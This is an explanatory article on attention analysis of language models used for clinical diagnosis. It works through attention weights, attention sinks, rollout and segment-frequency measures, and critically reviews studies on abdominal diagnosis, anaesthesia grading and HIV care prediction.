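# Attention analysis of language models in clinical diagnosis: measuring which parts of a patient record a model relies on, and what this shows about its reasoning

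## How a language model reads a patient record, and what an attention weight is

A large language model can take the text of a patient record as input and write a diagnosis as output. Attention analysis is one way to study how it gets from the record to the diagnosis. Inside the model, numbers called attention weights set how much each part of the record feeds into the computation behind each word of the answer. Researchers extract these weights, combine them and report which findings received the most weight. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using hospital records of three abdominal emergencies that doctors easily confuse: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and pancreatitis.

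Attention analysis is appealing because it might show that a model reasons as a surgeon does. Whether we can conclude this from high weights on the findings the surgeon would point to depends on what an attention weight is and what the rest of the model does with it.

### From text to tokens, and from tokens to an answer

Take a short invented note from an emergency department:

> Right lower abdominal pain. Fever. White cell count raised. Lipase normal. Diagnosis:

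The likely answer is appendicitis. Fever and a raised white cell count fit all three conditions, so they do little to distinguish between them. The location of the pain suggests appendicitis. Lipase is an enzyme that usually rises sharply in acute pancreatitis, so a normal value makes that diagnosis less likely.

Before the model runs, software splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's open Llama 3 models use a list of 128,000 tokens, with an average of 3.94 characters per token in English text. At that rate, this note would be about 22 tokens long. A common word such as "pain" usually gets one token, while "cholecystitis" is likely to need several.

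Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 3 model), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the transformer, for machine translation. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so the vector at each position gradually gains information from other positions.

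The model produces its answer one token at a time. After the last layer, it turns the vector at the final position (here the colon after "Diagnosis") into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps the first piece of "Appendicitis", adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

A mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. In "Lipase normal", the position of "normal" can take in information from "Lipase", but not the other way round. The model can therefore first represent the fact that the lipase is normal at the position of "normal". When a higher layer puts weight on that position, the vector there already mixes information from several words, so a researcher who counted only attention to "Lipase" could miss attention to the lipase result.

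### One head's weights over four tokens

The unit that produces attention weights is the attention head. Vaswani and colleagues defined its computation as

**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

For every position, the head multiplies the current vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked in rows, one row per position. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The number of entries in each query or key vector is d. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. These results are the attention weights, and the head uses them as proportions for mixing the value vectors.

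A toy head with d = 4 shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the query at the colon is (1, 2, 0, 1), and that only four earlier tokens matter:

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| fever | (1, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| raised | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| normal | (1, −1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

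Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes its output. In the toy head, leaving out the division would raise the weight on "pain" from 0.64 to 0.86.

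An attention weight is the proportion in which a token's value vector is mixed into the head's output, so the values matter as much as the weights. Suppose the first numbers in the four tokens' value vectors are 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 6. Multiplied by the weights, they contribute about 0.06, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.19 to the first number in the head's output. The word "normal" makes the largest contribution, even though it has only 3% of the attention.

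### Hundreds of heads, and no single answer

Real models run many heads in parallel in every layer and combine their outputs. Each head has its own queries and therefore its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer, because a single head would have to average over different kinds of information. Current models have far more. One of the models Li and colleagues studied is from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers of 28 heads for that size, or 784 in all. The Llama 3 models have 1,024, 5,120 or 16,128 heads, depending on size.

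These heads weight the record differently. One may put its largest weight on "pain" while another attends mostly to punctuation, and many give a large share of their weight to the first token, whatever it is (an attention sink). Each head also produces a new set of weights for every token of the answer. For a record of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 100, the 784 heads produce about 118 million weights on the record alone.

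What a model "attended to" depends on how researchers combine the attention weights: which layers and heads they include, which generated tokens they look at, and whether they average the weights or keep only the peaks. For each head and each generated token, Li and colleagues recorded only the input token with the largest weight, then counted how often it fell on a finding that is relevant under clinical guidelines. For the Qwen model, they then selected four of the 784 heads for special training. Another team could average the weights across all heads at the moment the model writes "Appendicitis" and get quite a different map of attention from the same run, without either map containing an error.

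Some newer models are harder to analyse through their attention weights. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts softmax attention, which keeps every earlier token as a separate entry, with linear attention, which folds earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size. Individual tokens can't be retrieved from that summary, so linear attention has no comparable set of softmax weights to inspect. Many recent models are hybrids that mix different kinds of layer. In the paper's inventory, hybrids make up none of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 and 17 of the 27 from 2026, although some of these mix only short-range and long-range softmax attention. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 has softmax attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, so an attention map of it would leave out three quarters of the layers in which information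 moves between positions. The older Qwen2.5 model has softmax weights in every layer, which makes it easier to study this way than many later models.

### Why medicine took up attention maps

Attention is older than the transformer. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a review for psychiatric researchers, traces it to a machine translation system that learned which parts of its input to emphasise. Neural networks predicted well, but their predictions came without explanations. Clinical researchers soon saw that attention weights might help supply them.

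Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, made the best-known early case for using attention to explain predictions. Their network processed coded health records from a pool of 263,683 patients, working back from the latest visit to imitate a doctor. It gave each visit an attention weight, and gave a second set of weights to the components of each visit's vector. It scored an AUC of 0.8705 in predicting heart failure, against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network, so providing an explanation did not seem to reduce accuracy. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.) Choi and colleagues gave much weaker evidence that the explanation was good. They walked through one patient, whose old skin complaints contributed little to the prediction and whose recent heart problems contributed a lot.

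When the attention weights are held fixed, RETAIN's score is a plain sum over the codes in the record, so anyone can calculate each code's exact share. Still, Choi and colleagues cautioned that the visit weight alone shows which visit was influential "but not why". In a transformer language model, dozens of layers of further computation lie between most attention weights and the answer, and there is no such sum.

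Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) then applied attention to free text in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, training a network to assign billing codes to hospital discharge summaries. The network computed a separate set of attention weights for each of nearly 9,000 codes, and the most heavily weighted snippet served as the explanation for that code. A physician rated snippets from this network and three other methods without knowing which method had chosen each one. For an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, attention picked out a passage about a damaged branch of the hepatic artery, which the physician rated as informative. For systolic heart failure, it picked out a passage about the mitral valve, which the physician did not rate as informative, while simple logistic regression picked out the words "systolic dysfunction" and got the top rating.

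In 2020 Sheu wrote, without argument, that attention "is an indicator of importance". Huang, Long and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2022 in *From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare*. They found that attention was the most common way to make a model interpretable, used in 11 of the papers. The practice had spread well ahead of the evidence for it, as only three of the 42 papers evaluated their explanations.

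### Plausible and faithful

When rating the snippets, the physician could judge whether each one looked like a good reason for a code, but couldn't see whether the network had used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

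Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who trusts a prediction of reoffending because the reasons shown look sensible. A doctor could likewise accept a wrong diagnosis because the highlighted findings look right.

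They think the claim that attention is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified, and note that it was already disputed. But they also think a strict pass-or-fail standard is useless, because any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail somewhere. It is more practical to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Both the distinction and the graded view are still used, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

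### Three claims about one finding

Much of the confusion over attention in diagnosis comes from treating three different claims as the same. The normal lipase result in the invented note can illustrate all three.

**The model attends to the finding.** This means that when the model writes "Appendicitis", a chosen head, or a chosen average of heads, puts a large weight on "Lipase normal". Anyone with access to the model's internals can check this by reading the weights. The claim describes one step of the computation. Li and colleagues write that their score for heads is not meant to establish that a head is causally responsible for a correct diagnosis.

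A model relies on a finding if its answer depends on that finding. For example, changing "Lipase normal" to "Lipase very high", with the rest of the record unchanged, switches the answer from appendicitis to pancreatitis. Establishing reliance requires altering the record and running the model again, because reading the attention weights cannot establish it.

An experiment outside medicine shows that a model can still answer correctly when one layer's attention to the relevant text falls sharply. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. They located the softmax layer where the lookup first happens, then disabled the attention-like part of the three linear layers just before it. The share of that softmax layer's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy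 stayed at 1.00 because later layers recovered the answer. Looking at that layer alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had stopped using the entry. In a model a tenth of the size, the corresponding change cut accuracy to 0.13, so a kind of layer that one model can do without can be close to essential in another.

**The model uses the finding correctly.** A normal lipase should make pancreatitis less likely. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that notes mentioning lipase often end in pancreatitis, so it favours that diagnosis whenever the word appears. Given the invented note, it answers "Pancreatitis". Its heads put heavy weight on the lipase result, and deleting the result changes the answer to "Appendicitis". The model attends to the result and relies on it, but treats evidence against pancreatitis as evidence for it. An attention map of this model could be perfectly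 faithful and still not reveal the error, because it would only highlight the lipase result, which any surgeon would want the model to consider.

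## Turning attention weights into a score for each token

An attention map gives each token in the record one number, and researchers have to get that number out of millions of weights. If they take a mean, the score of token j is

**s(j) = (1/N) Σ A(t, j)**

Here A(t, j) is the weight that position t gives to token j in one head. The sum runs over all the chosen layers, heads and positions, and N is the number of weights in the sum.

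### Choosing layers and heads

Suppose a small model reads the invented emergency note, and four of its heads have these weights at the colon after "Diagnosis". Heads A and B are in an early layer, and heads C and D are in the last layer.

| Token | A | B | C | D | Mean of all four | Mean of last layer | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.365 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
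| fever | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| raised | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.165 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

The mean of all four heads ranks "pain" first and "normal" last, which suggests that the model attended to the site of the pain and gave little attention to the lipase result. The maximum ranks "normal" first, and so does the mean of the last layer.

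A mean counts every head equally, so one specialised head barely affects the score in a large model. If one of 784 heads puts all its weight on "normal" and the others give it none, the token's mean score is 0.0013. Taking the maximum across heads would pick up that head's weight, but with 784 heads, at least one is likely to peak on almost any given token, whether or not that head matters for the diagnosis. Li and colleagues use annotated clinical evidence to select heads instead of averaging over all of them.

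### Choosing positions

In the invented note, the model uses the attention weights at the colon to predict the first piece of "Appendicitis". It is easy to take the weights at that piece by mistake, but they belong to the next step, so the resulting map would show attention from just after the model chose the word.

Long answers also complicate the scoring. Once the model has written the first token of "Appendicitis", the remaining tokens are nearly determined, and the heads can draw much of the information for predicting them from the token just written. Averaging over the whole answer mixes these easy predictions with the one that determined the diagnosis. If the model also writes an explanation, each new token can attend to the explanation so far, so the weights on the record no longer add up to 1.

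Some analyses count attention from every position in the record as well as from those in the answer, which favours early tokens. If four positions each spread their attention evenly over themselves and all earlier positions, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 in total, and the last receives 0.25. The first token scores about eight times as high because more positions can attend to it. Counting attention only from the answer's positions avoids this problem, since all of them can attend to the whole record.

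Finally, researchers have to combine the weights of word pieces into a score for each word. If "cirrhosis" consists of three pieces with weights 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, it scores 0.06 by addition and 0.02 by averaging. A one-piece word with a weight of 0.04 would rank below "cirrhosis" by addition but above it by averaging. Addition favours long medical terms, which are often the words a clinician hopes to see ranked highest.

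### Two clinical studies

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to grade patients before surgery on a scale from I, for a healthy patient, to V. Their data came from 24,491 patients at one hospital in Taiwan. For the attention analysis, they averaged the attention weights across all heads in the last layer, joined word pieces into phrases, and listed the 30 phrases with the most attention in individual cases. For one grade III patient, the list included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old".

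The paper's methods section describes this attention as going to the final output token, but a figure caption describes it as going from that token to the phrases. If the model's mask blocks attention to later positions, only the caption's version is possible. Even then, "final output token" could mean the class label itself, in which case the scores measure attention after the model had already chosen the class.

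Many of the top phrases look sensible, but Chen and colleagues also found highly attended tokens that were "nonspecific or administrative". They conclude that attention offers exploratory insights rather than a definitive account of the mechanism, but elsewhere they write that the maps "further confirm" a focus that mirrors clinical reasoning. The evidence fits the more cautious conclusion better, because a handful of sensible-looking cases cannot confirm how the model reasons.

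In the same paper, XGBoost, a decision-tree method with no attention, used weighted word counts and classified 81.5% of patients correctly, against 78.0% for the language model (these are micro-F1 scores, which here equal accuracy). On 694 records short enough for every model to read in full, the language model was slightly ahead, at 87.9% against 87.3%. Words like "cirrhosis" evidently predict the grade well enough for word counts to work, so their prominence in an attention map is weak evidence that the model reasons about the patient.

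When Chen and colleagues left the planned anaesthetic out of the input, the language model's score fell from 0.780 to 0.734, but the terms they single out from the attention maps are diseases, age and abnormal test results. In preparing the text, they removed common English words from earlier discharge notes using a software toolkit's standard list. That list normally includes "no" and "not", so a highlighted "diabetes" could come from a sentence that ruled diabetes out.

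In *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, Wei, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, on records from Tanzania's national HIV programme. The model predicts whether a patient will miss treatment, have a high viral load or drop out of care. One version used only summaries that Llama had generated from the records, and another used both the summaries and the records. The second version predicted dropout from care with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for boosted decision trees. For viral load, both methods had an AUC of 0.68.

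The paper's main text defines attention scores as weights showing each token's relative importance for the output. It leaves the extraction method to a supplement and does not specify which layers, heads or positions the scores come from. In the version given only summaries, the top keywords were "sex", "age", "gaps in follow-up care", "delayed appointments", "missed appointments" and "ART adherence" (ART is antiretroviral therapy). The decision trees relied most on age and the number of pills, followed by time since diagnosis and weight. Wei and colleagues interpret this contrast as a sign that the language model has a "nuanced understanding" of patients' engagement with care.

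Part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. The prompt that produced the summaries suggested describing "periods of missed or delayed appointments" and gaps in follow-up care related to ART adherence, so these phrases, which are nearly the same as the top keywords, were likely to appear in the summaries. The study's list of predictors has no variable called "missed appointments", only scheduled and actual visit dates. The two charts also show different measures. Importance scores for decision trees generally measure how much a variable changes the predictions or reduces their error, and attention weights do not.

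The language model also makes its three predictions in a single sentence, each at a different position. The study gives one attention chart per version of the model, so a reader can't tell whether "missed appointments" mattered for predicting dropout, viral load or both.

### Attention sinks

In many models, the largest share of attention goes to a token with no clinical content. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that a standard model gave the first token an average of 46.7% of its attention across layers, and 83% in one layer. The first token is often just a marker for the start of the text. Tokens that draw this much attention are called attention sinks. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, so their content can't be the reason they draw attention.

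Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token becomes a sink in models of the Llama and Qwen families:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so in each early layer the attention part applies a fixed transformation to it, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.
2. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward part amplifies, making a few entries enormous.
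3. Before the next attention part, the model rescales the vector. The few huge entries dominate, and the result is almost the same whatever the token was.
4. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, and many heads learn queries that match it.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 98.4% of the tokens in the vocabulary develop these extreme values when they come first. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them later in the text. Clinical notes contain many of both, so removing only the first token may leave other sinks in the scores.

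Softmax helps explain why models learn this. It makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful, and a nearly constant first token is a convenient place for it. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by training 7-billion-parameter models with a gate, a learned multiplier that can reduce a head's output. When the gate depended on the vector at the current position, a measure of how widespread sinks are fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, and text prediction got no worse. With a fixed gate, the measure was still 42.2%. This is good evidence that sinks let a model switch off heads when they aren't needed, and that a suitable gate makes sinks unnecessary.

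Sinks may also have other functions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) discusses the possibility that they slow the mixing of information between tokens, which could keep the tokens' vectors distinct. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an argument that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. If so, deleting the sink from an attention map would remove part of what the model uses.

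Researchers can delete it in more than one way. Take two heads at the colon after "Diagnosis":

| Token | Head E | Head F | Mean | Sink removed after averaging | Sink removed from each head first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | – |
| pain | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| fever | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| raised | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
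| normal | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The last two columns show the remaining scores, rescaled to add up to 1. Removing the sink after averaging doubles all the remaining scores and leaves their order unchanged. Removing it from each head first gives "normal" the highest score, because head E then counts as much as head F, although head E gave the record only 10% of its attention. If a large sink means that a head is mostly switched off, the second method gives idle heads far too much influence. It seems better to average first and report the sink's share alongside the scores.

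Counting peaks has the same problem. Head E's peak is the first token, and an analyst who excludes that token will instead count "normal", which has a weight of 0.07.

Sinks distort last-layer scores more in some models than in others. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B cancels the first token's extreme values only in its final feed-forward part, after the last round of attention. Qwen2.5 7B starts cancelling them just before its last round of attention. Qiu and colleagues observed that their model's final layer tended to attend to individual tokens within the text. Researchers who average the last layer's attention, as Chen and colleagues did, therefore need to measure the sink in their own model, because a figure from another model may not apply.

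### Mixed positions and attention rollout

Even without attention sinks, an attention weight in a late layer is hard to attribute to a single word, because the vector at each position already mixes information from several words.

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace such weights back to the input. The method averages the heads in each layer, adds an allowance for the information that stays at its own position, and multiplies the layers together:

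**R(ℓ) = ½ (A(ℓ) + I) · R(ℓ − 1), with R(0) = I**

A(ℓ) is the matrix of averaged attention weights in layer ℓ. I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the existing vector at each position being carried forward when the model adds a layer's output to it. Each row of the final R corresponds to one position and gives the share of it that the method attributes to each input token.

This example uses only the tokens "Lipase", "normal" and the colon, in a model with two layers. In the first layer, "normal" attends to "Lipase" with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while "Lipase" and the colon attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the colon attends to "Lipase" with weight 0.1, to "normal" with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.3.

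In the second layer alone, the colon's attention weight on "normal" is six times its weight on "Lipase". Rollout halves the weights and adds the allowance, so the colon's row becomes 0.05 for "Lipase", 0.30 for "normal" and 0.65 for the colon itself. After the first layer, the vector at "normal" is 0.4 "Lipase" and 0.6 "normal". "Lipase" therefore gets 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.17, and "normal" gets 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. These nearly equal scores reflect the fact that the two words form one finding.

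Sinks can ruin this calculation in a deep model. The first token attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Suppose every other position in every layer gives the first token 46.7% of its attention, the average Qiu and colleagues measured. After the halving, each layer moves about 23% of the remaining share to the first token. After 28 layers, less than 0.1% would be left for the rest of the record. Researchers could remove the sink in every layer, but they would have to decide again how much the mostly idle heads should count.

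Rollout also assumes that every layer keeps exactly half of the old information, though models don't have to. It leaves out the feed-forward parts. Because all its numbers are positive, it cannot show that the normal lipase counted against pancreatitis.

### Large weights on small values

Rollout ignores the value vectors, which matter as much as the weights. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers multiply the two and measure the size of the product:

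**contribution(t, j) = ‖A(t, j) · v(j) · W‖ = A(t, j) · ‖v(j) · W‖**

Here v(j) is the value vector of token j, W is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to the head, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

This often helps with sinks, because many sink tokens have short value vectors. Suppose that in head E the transformed value vector has length 0.1 for the first token and 3 for "normal". The first token then contributes 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "normal" contributes 0.07 × 3 = 0.21, so the lipase result ranks above the sink without anyone having to choose which tokens to delete.

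However, a vector's length doesn't capture its direction. If one head adds (2, 0) from "normal" and another adds (−2, 0), the lengths sum to 4 even though the two contributions cancel out. Adding the vectors before measuring their length fixes this within a layer, but it still doesn't show whether the result favours appendicitis or pancreatitis, or whether later layers use it. The vectors also come from positions that already mix several words, so a researcher would also need a method like rollout, which rests on its own assumptions.

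### When the weights are unavailable

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Companies that offer closed models usually return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, and outsiders can't extract attention weights from either. People still use the word "attention" when discussing such models. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-o1 how knowledge of the transformer could help doctors interpret its answers. One of their examples is a stroke case in which ChatGPT-4 wrote a rehabilitation plan "by focusing on the most relevant details". That description is based only on the plan. Fuellen and colleagues caution that terms like "focus" need careful use and that a model's account of its own workings is only a hypothesis. The description of the stroke case should be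 treated as a hypothesis too.

Open models can also leave no attention weights to inspect, because fast attention software such as FlashAttention works through the text in blocks and never stores the full table. For a record and answer totaling 1,600 tokens, the tables for 784 heads would hold about 2 billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 32,000 tokens they would need about 1.6 terabytes. Researchers can switch to slower software that keeps the tables, or save the queries and keys and recalculate only the rows they need. In the 1,600-token case, the rows for one answer position hold 1.25 million weights across all the heads.

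In hybrid models such as Qwen3.5, the linear-attention layers have no softmax weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 such layers and only 24 with softmax attention over the full text. Sparse-attention layers do have softmax weights, but only for the tokens that an earlier selection step or a fixed pattern lets through, so a finding may have no weight because it was excluded before the weights were computed.

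The 24 softmax layers in Kimi K3 also have gates like those Qiu and colleagues tested. In their model, the gates cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce this effect in models with about a million parameters, though results at that size are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Where a gate does work, the attention map has less of a sink to remove, but the map becomes misleading in another way, because the weights in a head still add up to 1 when the gate has reduced the head's output to almost nothing. A researcher who averages those weights without multiplying them by the gate will count findings that barely reached the rest of the model.

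## Counting which record segments receive the most attention

Token scores describe one record at a time. To compare models over hundreds of patients, researchers need units that recur across records with the same meaning. A single token's meaning can change between records, since "normal" may describe a lipase result in one and an ultrasound scan in the next. Li and colleagues therefore group tokens into segments, such as a description of pain or a laboratory result, and calculate how often each segment is among the most attended parts of a record. They call this frequency the Inference Attention Frequency.

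### From ten tokens to a frequency

The calculation has six steps:

1. The model reads a patient record and generates a diagnosis.
2. The researchers take the ten tokens in the input that received the most attention during generation.
3. They map each of these tokens to the segment that contains it.
4. They discard segments that they consider trivial or uninformative.
5. They repeat this for every record and count how often each remaining segment comes up.
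6. They divide each count by the number of times the segment occurs in the dataset.

In symbols, the frequency of segment s is

**F(s) = H(s) / N(s)**

where H(s) is the number of times s is among the most attended segments and N(s) is the number of times it occurs.

Without the division, common findings would dominate. Suppose "abdominal pain" occurs in 250 records and is on the list for 100 of them, while "pain in the right lower abdomen" occurs in 60 and is on the list for 45. "Abdominal pain" ranks higher by raw count, but its frequency is 0.40, compared with 0.75 for "pain in the right lower abdomen". The division does not correct for a segment's length or for chance.

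An invented outpatient record, with an instruction in front of it, shows the procedure at work:

> Name the most likely diagnosis. Abdominal pain for two days. Pain now in the right lower abdomen. Nausea. Temperature 38.2. White cell count 14.8. Lipase normal. Diagnosis:

Suppose that the model answers "Appendicitis" and that these ten tokens received the most attention:

| Rank | Token | Segment | Kept? |
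|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text marker | none | no |
| 2 | "diagnosis" | instruction | no |
| 3 | full stop after "days" | punctuation | no |
| 4 | "right" | pain in the right lower abdomen | yes |
| 5 | "lower" | pain in the right lower abdomen | yes |
| 6 | "14" | white cell count 14.8 | yes |
| 7 | final colon | punctuation | no |
| 8 | "pain" | abdominal pain for two days | yes |
| 9 | "abdomen" | pain in the right lower abdomen | yes |
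| 10 | "Nausea" | nausea | yes |

Six of the ten tokens remain, and they fall in four segments. For each of those segments, H and N both rise by one. For the temperature and the lipase result, only N rises, so this record lowers their frequencies. The lipase result counts as a miss even though it is normal and is the best evidence against pancreatitis in the record.

Three of the surviving tokens belong to the same segment, which could count once or three times. Suppose that "pain in the right lower abdomen" occurs in 80 records and has three tokens on the list in 50 of them. Its frequency is 0.63 if the segment counts once per record and 1.88 if it counts once per token. Li and colleagues do not state which rule they use, but they describe the frequency as a proportion, which cannot exceed 1, so they probably count the segment once per record.

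### Two groups of patients

Li and colleagues used two sets of records. One, the Consistent Diagnosis Cohort, has 2,143 patients: 957 with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis and 538 with pancreatitis. It comes from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The team kept only records that contained a physical examination, laboratory tests and an imaging report. They removed patients who had another major diagnosis or whose account of the present illness already named one of the three diseases.

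This selection produces fairly easy cases. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues had drawn 2,400 patients with four abdominal diseases from the same database, and Li and colleagues partly followed their method of preparing the data. Both datasets have 957 appendicitis cases, so the patients are probably the same. For 791 of them (82.7%), the radiologist's report directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. A model can often diagnose such a patient from one phrase. When Hager and colleagues gave four doctors the full information on 20 appendicitis patients, three diagnosed all 20 correctly.

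The Discrepant Diagnosis Cohort is harder. It contains Chinese outpatient records from a university hospital in Zhejiang, dated 2010 to 2021, for patients whose first diagnosis differed from the final one. A patient with cholecystitis, for example, might first have been diagnosed with pancreatitis or gallstones. Of the 263 patients, 103 had appendicitis, 54 had cholecystitis and 106 had pancreatitis. Many of the records have missing information or confusing symptoms. Because of this selection, the doctors who made the first diagnoses would score zero, so comparing the models' accuracy with theirs would not be meaningful.

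The cohorts also differ in language, country and type of care, so if a model does worse on the second cohort, ambiguous symptoms are only one possible reason.

### Attention and accuracy rise and fall together

Li and colleagues calculated the attention frequencies on the second cohort for two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-distill. The two share an architecture, but DeepSeek-distill's developers trained it to imitate R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. Each model came in three versions. The first was untuned. The second had standard fine-tuning on the first cohort with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The third was fine-tuned the same way, with an added penalty whenever a few selected heads put too little attention on annotated clinical evidence.

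Accuracy on the second cohort was as follows:

| Model | Untuned | Standard fine-tuning | Attention training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70.4% | 67.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-distill | 32.8% | 28.1% | 42.2% |

The attention results had the same order. For both models, the attention-trained version attended to the most different segments and did so most often, followed by the untuned version and then the version with standard fine-tuning. The Qwen versions also attended to more segments, and more often, than the corresponding DeepSeek-distill versions.

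Li and colleagues report that only the attention-trained versions consistently favoured informative segments, such as localised pain and abnormal laboratory results. The other versions gave too much attention to generic terms that barely help distinguish the three diseases. They suggest that standard fine-tuning may not be enough to direct a model's attention to important cues, and that DeepSeek-distill's narrower coverage indicates that it recognises diagnostic cues less well in ambiguous records.

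If attention and accuracy were unrelated, the three versions of a model would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six. For two independent models, this would happen in both one time in 36. But these two models share an architecture and went through the same two kinds of training, so their matching orders are weaker evidence of a link than matches from independent models would be.

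We also can't learn much from the attention-trained versions about the link between attention to clinical evidence and correct diagnosis. Their training rewarded both, so each could have improved without causing the other. Their high attention frequencies mainly confirm that the training worked as intended and that its effect carried over to new records.

Only the comparison between the untuned versions and those with standard fine-tuning remains, since neither had a target for attention. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen and 4.7 for DeepSeek-distill, or about 9 and 12 patients out of 263. Attention to informative segments also fell in both models. But if attention in each model were equally likely to move with accuracy or against it, both models would show the same relationship, in one direction or the other, half the time by chance. Even a consistent link could arise without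 attention and accuracy affecting each other. Fine-tuning on English records from one American hospital may have made both models worse at reading Chinese notes, which could both reduce accuracy and scatter attention.

### How large the gains are

Attention training improved DeepSeek-distill's accuracy by 9.4 points, the largest gain in the table. However, the trained model scored only 42.2%, and answering "pancreatitis" for every patient would score 40.3%. Its attention fell on more clinically meaningful segments than before, but it did not use them well enough to diagnose reliably and still misdiagnosed more than half of the patients.

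Qwen's gain is less certain because it differs between two versions of the paper. The earlier version, which called the measure Reasoning Attention Frequency, reported accuracies of 70.1% for the untuned model, 66.5% after standard fine-tuning and 70.3% after attention training, a gain of 0.2 points over the untuned model. The later version reports a gain of 6.2 points, although its discussion section still describes Qwen's accuracy as "stable".

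The later gain amounts to about 16 patients, which would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if exactly one of the two models was right for 67 or more patients. The conversion to patients is approximate because four of the six percentages in the table, including 76.6%, do not match any whole number of patients out of 263. These percentages may be averages over several runs or over the three diseases.

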